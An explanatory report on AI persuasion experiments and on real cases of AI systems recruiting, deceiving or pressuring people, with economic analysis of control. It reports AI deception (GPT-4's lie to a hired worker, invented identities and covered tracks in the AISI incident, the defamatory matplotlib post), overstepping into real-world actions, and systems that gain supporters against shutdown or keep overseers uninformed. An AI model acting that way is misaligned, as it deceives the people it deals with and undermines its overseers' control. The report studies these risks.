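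The human persuaders came from four groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The other two groups were ordinary people recruited online and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

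| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best individual debater or layperson was an estimated 4 points behind the typical AI conversation. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

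The coached debaters had spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had influenced the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts in them. Their results improved by about a point, which could have been chance.

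The gap did close when Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds. These limits roughly matched the coached debaters, who had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical message of 54 words. Without the limits, the models had produced 294 words in under a second. With them, the estimated difference between the models and the debaters was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

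So the models beat the debaters by writing more than five times as much, not by arguing better word for word. The advantage is still real, since nobody outside an experiment makes a chatbot type at human speed. The set-up did exaggerate it somewhat, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text and had to wait for the other person's reply before they started typing. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium, since much of their skill lies in talking to people face to face. The experiments do not measure how a model would do on a doorstep.

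#### Donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, a firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers had told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

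Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI was more than three times as effective, but the difference was about 15p a person, and the donations came from money that participants had just received from the researchers. People may give more freely from a small windfall than from their wages. Linch, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, accepts the result but thinks the paper overstates it for this reason. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) doubts that fractions of a pound are a good guide to real decisions about giving.

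#### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who had discussed policies 5 to 10 months earlier, the AI models' effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the Save the Children experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others.

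These figures should discourage a political party that wants votes in the autumn, but they matter less for an AI system trying to get someone to do something once. A signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. Similarly, an engineer persuaded to fit a valve to a main has to remain convinced only until the job is finished, and by then may have practical reasons to leave the valve in place.

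### More claims, less accuracy

Several of the researchers behind these experiments work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In an earlier and larger project, AISI studied what makes some models more persuasive than others, testing 19 models on more than 700 political issues. It counted over 76,000 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives the number as more than 42,000. The figures probably differ because many people took part more than once.

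On average, the models moved people's views by about 10 points out of 100. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model. Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than how developers later trained and instructed them. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, which would turn a change of 10 points into one of about 15. Instructions to the model changed the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the person's views and background added little.

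Training and instructions affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does, so the most persuasive systems may not be limited to a few companies. A small organisation could take a model that anyone can download and make it considerably more persuasive than its developers intended.

The instruction that worked best was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But when the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of ones it knows well and starts using ones it doesn't know well.

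The comparison with the debaters fits this explanation. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down models about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of humans and models, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

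A persuasive model can still be accurate. Some of the models in the debating experiments made fewer mistakes than the humans, and others made far more. But an operator who trains a system only for results gets no warning when accuracy starts to fall, because the people the system talks to don't react to the change. Instructing the system to stick to the truth can help, as it did in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

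These findings are mostly about opinions. In the petition experiments, facts about the issue did little extra to make people sign, but Claude raised money for Save the Children with facts. The kind of fact may explain the difference, since Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would do, not how badly off the children were. At the utility, the system might cite forty years of pipe failures to convince an engineer that the main is in danger, then get the valve fitted by pointing out that the job would take two hours on Thursday and spare the night crew a drive.

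### A month of daily conversations

In all these experiments, people had no history with the AI and usually talked to it for 15 minutes or less. An engineer uses the same advisory system every working day. Daily contact might give a system a different kind of influence, based more on the person's habit of talking to it than on its arguments.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, AISI and elsewhere, made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity directly, in finer steps than written instructions allow. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest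 in the user. The colder ones were formal and distant. Some participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and others politics.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was down to 4 points as they got used to the warm versions. Over the same month, participants became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. They also came to feel less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern that psychologists know from research on dependence.

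At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took a little time and gained them nothing. About 44% did. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Some of this is surely politeness, since people also say please and thank you to chatbots. Many participants said goodbye even to the coldest version, and overall there was no clear difference between the warm and cold versions.

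The study's most relevant measure for getting people to act is reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between conversations, acting on its advice and using its information. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones, even though people did not find the warm versions more helpful. The subject of the conversations affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month.

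These effects are modest, and four weeks with the warm versions did not measurably help or harm people's emotional or social health. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated that one extra person would fall into that group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. A rating of sadness does not establish addiction, however. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review found that such bonds can mean a lot to people, but that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

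Kirk and colleagues never had the AI ask its users for a favour, so the trial cannot show whether people who were sad to say goodbye would have signed, paid for or fitted something because the AI asked. Attachment probably makes people at least somewhat more willing to do what the AI asks, given how much people do for their friends, but the size of the effect is unknown. The question matters for current products because the typical model released in 2025 was already a little more than halfway from the unaltered Llama model to the version that produced the most attachment.

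### Where is this influence outside the studies?

By December 2026 there was substantial laboratory evidence that AI systems can persuade people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers dozens of AISI's own studies, with more than 80,000 participants. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in elections and on social media and found almost none, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems.

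Tadepalli's most striking example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

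This example is a poor test of the experiments' findings, because an advertisement made with AI is still a one-way message, and conversations worked much better in the experiments. Elections and polling errors also have many causes, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. But the example does rule out an effect large enough to outweigh all the other causes.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more useful because they come from a setting close to the experiments. One campaign used chatbots to text with voters, and only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. At that rate, a campaign that sent 100,000 texts seeking petition signatures would get about 1,700 replies. If its chatbot then did as well as the models in the petition experiments, it would gain between about 220 and 335 signatures. The effect would fall from 13–20 in every hundred people to two or three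 in every thousand, because nobody was paying the voters to reply.

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes a similar but more general argument that getting people's attention, or changing a view they already hold, is much harder than persuading people who are listening. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuasion by AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That would save a campaign about a quarter to a half of its money, which is useful but far less than the low price of running a chatbot would suggest.

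Foreign influence operations look just as ineffective in Tadepalli's account. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject got past the second level on a six-level scale of how widely such material spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report dates from 2024, when the models were much weaker, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it may miss more skilful ones.

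#### Replies to the sceptics

Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the AI accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's users. In a more controlled test, OpenAI had paid contractors to rate the same model's written arguments against human ones from the forum, and the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

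The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, and the comparison is rough because the two percentiles measure different things. Linch still sees reason to think that ethical experiments understate what a dishonest system can do, since they seldom allow a model to invent a sympathetic past. The objection that participants were paid doesn't apply to this trial, but the objection about attention does, because people who post on that forum have asked strangers to argue with them. Overall, Linch gives more weight to how little influence is visible in the world than to the experiments, and cautiously places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader.

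Another reply is that AI does influence people, but in ways that are hard to see. People often fail to notice when an adviser is steering them, and if AI mainly mobilises those who already agree, its effect won't show up as a swing in opinion. Both points are true, but one could use them to explain away a lack of evidence for almost any hidden influence. Large-scale mobilisation should still show up in turnout, donations or signatures.

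The sceptics' argument is strongest for campaigns that have to win strangers' attention, and much weaker for systems that people already listen to. Hundreds of millions of people choose to open a chatbot every week, often to ask what they should do. An engineer reads the advisory system's messages as part of the job. Participants in the experiments were paid to read what an AI wrote, which is artificial for a campaign but realistic for an office. A workplace system also has the employer's authority behind its requests, which the models in the experiments lacked.

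The actions were easy, which is a more serious problem for applying these results to the valve. Participants gave a name, an email address or a few pence, or spent a minute clicking, and the effect was weakest where the task took the most effort. Fitting the valve would take hours and need other people's permission. If it went wrong, the engineer would be held responsible for a flooded street.

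## Have AI systems already recruited people to do things?

Outside the experiments, people have assembled gym equipment for one AI system, staffed a shop for another and, according to a lawsuit, driven to a site near an airport with knives because a chatbot told them to. The cases differ in who set the goal, whether anyone told the system to use people, whether it deceived them and whether they carried out the task. Where the origin of the task is known, a person usually set the goal and the system at most chose the means.

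### The worker who asked about a robot

The best-known case is from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, was testing whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The evaluators had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

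The evaluators gave the model a good deal of help in the test, according to their later notes. The model couldn't operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out the steps it proposed and told it what happened. The researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit. OpenAI's short summary of the test left out most of the evaluators' role, and many news reports said the model had thought up the whole scheme. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed the notes in 2023, concluded that the model had received far more human guidance and acted far less independently than most people had been led to believe.

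The evaluators set the goal and proposed hiring a person, but nobody told the model to lie. It made up the false excuse when the worker's question threatened the task. The evaluators also found that GPT-4 could not copy itself and keep itself running without help. The test is now mostly of historical interest, because current AI agents can use a browser, a phone line and a payment card without a researcher operating them.

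### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, the website set up for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. An agent can connect to the site, search for workers by skill and location, and book one without a human making the booking. Within two weeks the site reported 4.8 million visits and 539,000 registered workers. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. It also described an AI agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone, who delivered more. The organisers had presumably set the goal, but the agent appears to have chosen to hire someone.

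These numbers make the market look much larger than it was. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February. One posting can ask for hundreds of workers, for example to follow a social media account, and the 303 postings had places for 12,049 workers in total. The site's homepage gave the same number as its total of "bounties", its word for jobs. Semafor's figure probably also counts places, not postings.

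Workers filled very few of those places, despite tens of thousands of applications. The total was somewhere between about 100 and 300 of 12,049, depending on which of the paper's numbers are right. The paper reports at one point that 97.4% of the postings were at least partly filled, but that figure seems to come from dividing 295 filled places by 303 postings. Its tables show more than half the postings still open and 0.8% of places filled. Some of the finished jobs also look doubtful, since 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed had no worker recorded as hired. One of the researchers tried a job that involved following an Instagram page and sent proof, but never got a reply or payment.

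#### Who was doing the hiring?

Of the 303 postings, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, meaning that software submitted them directly instead of someone filling in a form on the website. This is a minimum for automated posting, because a program can also fill in a web form. But some or all of the 99 may have come from simple scripts that post prewritten jobs without AI, rather than from AI agents hiring people on their own initiative.

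Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs of automation and found many. The busiest account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under names that included "Claude" and "User". Some postings told workers to send their results to an address that only a program on the poster's own machine could read. Software therefore probably sent the postings, but we can't tell from these signs who wanted the work done. In one posting, an account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, saying "I need a body." An AI agent may have written that without being asked, an agent's owner may have told it to play a character, or a person may have written it as a joke. The researchers found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents going beyond what their owners wanted.

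Workers on the site have even less information about who is hiring them. Each posting has a label for the type of employer, which is "human" by default. 300 of the 303 postings have that label, including all 99 from programmatic channels, so the label can mislead workers even if nobody lies. Employers can also change their display names whenever they like. A person who accepts a job therefore can't reliably tell whether the employer is a human, an AI agent or a simple script.

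Some of the jobs had obvious harmful uses. Seven came from an automated system that paid people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and confirm facts like its opening hours. These calls are harmless in themselves but could also help someone prepare a fraud. Other jobs involved opening batches of accounts, passing identity checks on financial sites or posing as somebody else in job interviews. The interview posting came through the ordinary web page, so its author was most likely a human fraudster.

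The median pay across all the postings was $25 a worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. The paper's abstract gives this figure for the abusive jobs, but most kinds of abusive job paid less. The median was $13 for opening accounts, $10 for gathering or checking information and $1 for boosting a social media account.

The researchers also tested whether simple screening could have caught the abusive postings. They wrote seven rules to detect warning signs, such as requests to open accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 postings (17.2%), and the researchers counted only one of these as a false alarm. That count probably overstates the rules' accuracy. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the same 303 postings, and their breakdown of abusive postings by type adds up to only 35, so the status of at least 16 flagged postings is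 unclear. A fraudster who knew the rules could also reword an advertisement to avoid them. But the site seems to have had no such filter, and even a simple one would have stopped the most blatant requests.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, has gone furthest in letting an agent employ people. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how the company started with a small job, telling its office agent, Bengt, to assemble a gym. Bengt had a phone and a camera but couldn't do the physical work, so it found a worker online, gave instructions by phone, watched the progress through the camera, paid the worker and left a good review. Bengt did not tell the worker that it was an AI, and the company lists this among the mistakes it learned from.

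Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop for the next agent, Luna, and gave it $100,000, a company card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It told Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a store and make a profit. The company's launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, presents the decision to hire people as Luna's own conclusion. That is true only in a narrow sense. A shop on a city street needs someone to unlock the door, so telling an agent to open one comes close to telling it to find staff.

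Luna advertised on Indeed and elsewhere and interviewed 20 candidates by phone. The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, told Leib that they watched the hiring without stepping in (*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026). Luna sometimes offered a job after three minutes on the phone, and it turned down computer scientists because they lacked retail experience. It hired two full-time workers. By August it had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*.

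#### What the applicants knew

According to Andon Labs' website, as quoted by Leib, Luna disclosed being an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". Luna explained that mentioning it in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Such explanations can be unreliable, but this one fits what Luna did. Applicants normally assume that the manager hiring them is human. Leaving that assumption uncorrected because the truth would put them off is deception by selection, though a mild form, because nobody lied and anyone who asked got an honest answer.

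The people Luna hired do not seem to have been harmed much. Felix Johnson, one of the first two, told reporters about being wary because AI scams are common in recruitment. "I mean, an AI hired me," Moneywise quotes Johnson as saying. Luna also behaved clearly better than GPT-4 did in its test, where the worker did ask whether it was a robot and GPT-4 lied.

#### How much of a boss is it?

Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wrote at the launch, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." The company also has to approve large purchases.

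According to The Next Web's account of the logs, the AI Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to search its records for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Headlines in August 2026 nevertheless described the case as the first time an AI had fired a human, and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) describes the decision as Luna's.

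Luna is also not very good at the job. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. By late April it had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales, while rent was about $7,500 a month. One of its workers told Pirate Wires that, as a supervisor, it hardly existed. The experiment shows that an AI agent can get people to turn up for work week after week for an ordinary wage. But it is weak evidence about persuasion, because the workers knew the terms, were paid for their time and had a company backing the promise of pay.

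### Pressure on people who can say no

An AI agent can need people's permission as much as it needs the labour of hired workers. Anyone may use the code of an open-source program and propose changes to it, but a change is added only if one of the volunteers who maintain the program approves it. In 2026 two AI agents tried to pressure maintainers, and neither achieved its goal.

#### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

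Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make the program faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human behind each contribution and had set this easy task aside for beginners. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that named the maintainer and alleged prejudice, insecurity and territorial behavior. Shambaugh wrote on a personal website that the post mixed real facts with invented ones. The agent later published an apology, and its change stayed out of the program.

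The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write the attack. The owner said they had deployed it to find and fix problems in scientific software, and had given it a written personality that included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. If this is true, the agent chose the target and method itself while working with a goal and combative style its owner had given it. Outsiders can't verify the account, and an owner who had ordered the attack would have reason to deny it.

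The agent made no threat before Shambaugh decided, so the post was not quite coercion. It could still work like a threat to other volunteers. Those who have read about the case know that refusing an agent's code may bring a public attack, which other people and AI systems will find when they search for the volunteer's name. Approving a mediocre change is an easy way to avoid that.

#### The UK AI Security Institute incident

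The July 2026 incident at AISI was more serious, because the agent relied on deception and tried to get harmful code approved. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on cyber security challenges, in which an AI agent has to find protected data inside a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 test runs, agents went beyond the test and took actions on the real internet aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

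In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to approve the code, using several identities it had invented. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

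The maintainer saw what the code was and refused. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only inside an isolated system built for the purpose. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because a person was alert, with no technical barrier as a backup. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and shut everything down within about an hour.

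The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That fraction isn't an estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity.

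AISI also gives several reasons for caution about its set-up. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the models differed from the versions available to the public. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought one necessary. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. An agent that believes this and has internet access is more likely to misbehave. But the fault does not explain everything, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

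The evidence so far is mixed, and AISI can't say when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. This matters for judging the model, because an agent that lied to people it thought were fictional may still behave well in an office, while one that knew they were real was willing to deceive strangers to finish an exercise. The agent's belief made no difference to the maintainer, who faced the same invented colleagues either way.

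The institute set the goal but never told the agent to deceive anyone or to work through people. The agent did so because it needed a person's approval to reach the goal, as the argument from goals predicts. In the 2023 GPT-4 test, a researcher suggested using a hired worker and operated the browser. In 2026 the agent worked without such help. It chose whom to approach, invented the characters and kept going for an extended period, against the wishes of the people running the test.

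### Chatbots and the people attached to them

In the remaining cases, people talked to a chatbot for weeks or months and then acted on what came out of the conversations, though there was no task in the usual sense.

The most serious allegation is in a lawsuit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025. According to the complaint, Jonathan came to believe that Google's chatbot, Gemini, was a conscious being in love with him, and the chatbot sent him on a series of real-world missions. In one of them, he allegedly took knives to a storage site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot, destroy it and leave no witnesses. No truck came. The complaint says that Gemini later encouraged him to end his life. Google has responded that it designs Gemini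 not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

These are one side's claims, and a lawyer's selected extracts from a very long record can mislead. If they are accurate, no one planned the errands in the ordinary sense. Google had no use for a wrecked truck, and the allegations could be true without the chatbot having had a lasting plan. A system that continues a story in whatever direction keeps the user engaged can end up issuing instructions, and a user who no longer sees it as a story may carry them out. In an earlier case, the plan came more clearly from a person. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it had encouraged him.

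#### Campaigning for a chatbot

Far more people have done something milder and defended a chatbot they like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, thousands of users protested under slogans such as "keep4o". Some described losing a friend. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests.

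OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o a few months earlier because of the model's flattery. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised its own defence, although some users posted appeals that it had helped them write. Most of the campaigners were customers who wanted a product they valued, as drinkers did when Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, and they had every right to ask for it. But it is uncomfortable that the model had to do so little to gain their support. Training a system to please people will also, as a side effect, give it supporters who object when its developer tries to switch it off.

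Other users have spread a chatbot's words. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) collected public posts by people whose chatbots had taken on a mystical personality with a name and a mission over long conversations. The users posted manifestos their chatbots had written, argued for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. Many of the early cases involved GPT-4o. Lopez compares the pattern to a parasite, which needs no intentions to spread by changing its host's behaviour.

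The collection shows that this happened but not how often, because the author searched for these posts and had no count of users who had similar conversations and dismissed them. It is also hard to tell whether the AI systems were using the posters or the other way round. Some posters were clearly unwell, while others seem to have enjoyed a shared fiction.

### The cases compared

The entries for Gavalas follow the complaint, which Google disputes.

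| Case | Who set the goal? | Did anyone tell the system to use people? | Did it deceive them? | Did they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the hired worker, 2023 | Evaluators | Yes, a researcher suggested it | Yes, it lied when asked | Yes |
| RentAHuman postings, 2026 | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | Employer labels were unreliable | Many applied, few got work |
| Bengt and the gym | Andon Labs | No, but the job needed hands | It did not disclose being an AI | Yes |
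| Luna's shop, 2026 | Andon Labs | Not in so many words | It left out being an AI unless asked | Yes, for wages |
| MJ Rathbun and matplotlib, 2026 | Its owner, by the owner's account | No, by the same account | It published invented details | No |
| AISI incident, 2026 | AISI | No | Yes, with invented identities | No, the maintainer refused |
| Gavalas (alleged), 2025 | Nobody clearly did | No | Yes, about the truck and about itself | Yes, but no truck came |
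| Users who campaigned or spread messages, 2025–26 | Mostly the users | No | Unclear | Yes, often unasked |

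## Who is in control, and who is responsible, when an AI assigns the work?

An AI system that hires someone usually connects a user who wants something done with a worker the user never meets. If the job goes badly or turns out to be a crime, it can be hard to say which of them was in control. Economists have studied a simpler arrangement for decades, in which one party assigns a task and the other does it.

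### The principal-agent problem

In economics, the principal is the party that wants a task done and the agent is the party that does it. Suppose a water utility pays a contractor by the day to look for leaks. The utility wants the leaks found quickly, but the contractor earns more by taking longer. The utility can't see how hard the contractor is looking, and the contractor knows better than the utility how many leaks an honest search would find. Economists call this combination of different aims, unseen effort and unequal information the principal-agent problem. The utility could leave the contractor alone if they both had the same aims, and it would refuse to pay for idle days if it could see everything.

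*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual remedies: the principal can check the agent's qualifications before hiring, monitor the work and tie pay to results. Employers can also threaten dismissal. These remedies are imperfect even between people, since a contractor who earns a fee for each leak will skip the hard-to-find ones.

### An AI system in the middle

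The head of operations faces all three parts of the problem when giving a task to an AI agent. The agent's aims may differ from theirs because of its training, or because they described the goal badly. The agent may take hundreds of steps that they never look at, and it may know far more about the pipes than they do.

Pay doesn't help control an AI agent, because the agent has no use for wages. The nearest equivalent is the reward in training, but the developer controls that, and a badly chosen reward can teach a system to mislead people. Monitoring looks more promising, since software can record everything it does. But in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook points out that the technology would become very slow if a person had to review every decision. Reviewing only the critical decisions requires knowing which ones they are, and that can depend on details such as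 whether an otherwise routine email contains the company's secrets.

A user can shut down an AI agent in seconds, but the threat of dismissal keeps people honest only because they want to keep their jobs. It won't deter a system that is indifferent to being shut down, and one that is motivated to avoid shutdown has a reason to hide its actions from its user. Krook adds that it is unclear whom to punish. If a platform bans one copy of a model, the user can start another, and if it bans the model entirely, everyone else loses access too.

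Economists usually assume that the party doing the work knows more than the party assigning it. Guggenberger and colleagues, who reviewed 19 papers and interviewed 13 experts, found that when an AI agent assigns work to a person, each side has information the other lacks. An engineer can see that the valve chamber is flooded, while the software has only the data that somebody digitised. But the engineer can't see why the software assigned the job. One expert observed that people can at least guess what another person is thinking. Several said that workers remain in control because they can refuse, but workers can't easily judge when to refuse if they don't know the reasons for the instruction.

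The usual remedies work better when people do the work, because they need money and can lose it, but the remedies work unevenly. A photograph may prove that a valve is in place without showing whether the bolts are tight. A worker dropped by an algorithm may have nobody to appeal to. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, cites research linking the software that manages drivers and warehouse staff to stress, health risks and worse jobs.

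Problems can also be harder to report and trace when an AI agent sits between the user and the worker. A worker who notices something wrong will probably report it to the agent, which may not tell the user. If the result is bad, the user may not be able to tell whether the instructions or the work were at fault. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that each party should check the work of the party directly below it and take responsibility for it, as a building firm does for its subcontractors. It also proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an AI agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority.

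A building firm can take responsibility for its subcontractors because it has money, insurance and a reputation. An AI agent has none of these unless a person or company backs it, so the proposal works only if someone has agreed in advance to pay.

### Formal and real authority

The head of operations has the right to decide which jobs go ahead. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what happens.

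In their model, a boss and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing at random. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks the project that is best for the boss. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because the subordinate's favourite is usually worth something to the boss too. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails when the boss is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability:

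(1 − E) × e

Suppose the utility's advisory system is the subordinate and is informed 95% of the time. If the head of operations investigates carefully and is informed 80% of the time, the system makes 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, of the decisions. If the head is busy and informed only 10% of the time, the system makes about 86% of them. The head signs every order in both cases, so an inspector couldn't tell them apart from the signatures alone.

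The boss in the model chooses how much to investigate, and a good adviser makes investigating less worthwhile. The boss's gain from being informed is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the share of the best possible value that the boss gets from the adviser's favourite project and e is the probability that the adviser is informed. If α is 0.9, this expression equals 0.55 for a human adviser who is informed half the time and about 0.15 for a system that is informed 95% of the time. The benefit of checking falls by roughly three-quarters, so a sensible head of operations will check much less, and control passes to the system even though no one has been lazy or deceived.

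Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in a boss losing some control, because subordinates who expect to be overruled stop looking for good ideas. They show that a firm can gain by giving a boss more subordinates than the boss can properly supervise. This argument is much weaker for software, which doesn't lose interest when somebody rejects its proposals.

They also show when the subordinate benefits from sharing information that would make the boss's investigation easier, before anyone investigates. It benefits only if the boss's own choice would give it more than a fraction e of its best outcome. For a system with e at 0.95, getting 90% of its best outcome isn't enough. A system with its own goals could therefore want much the same things as the head of operations and still do better by keeping the head uninformed.

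Urgency also shifts control to the subordinate, because a boss with little time investigates less. A subordinate whose project the boss would reject may gain by proposing it at the last minute, although a late proposal can look suspicious.

#### What the model leaves out

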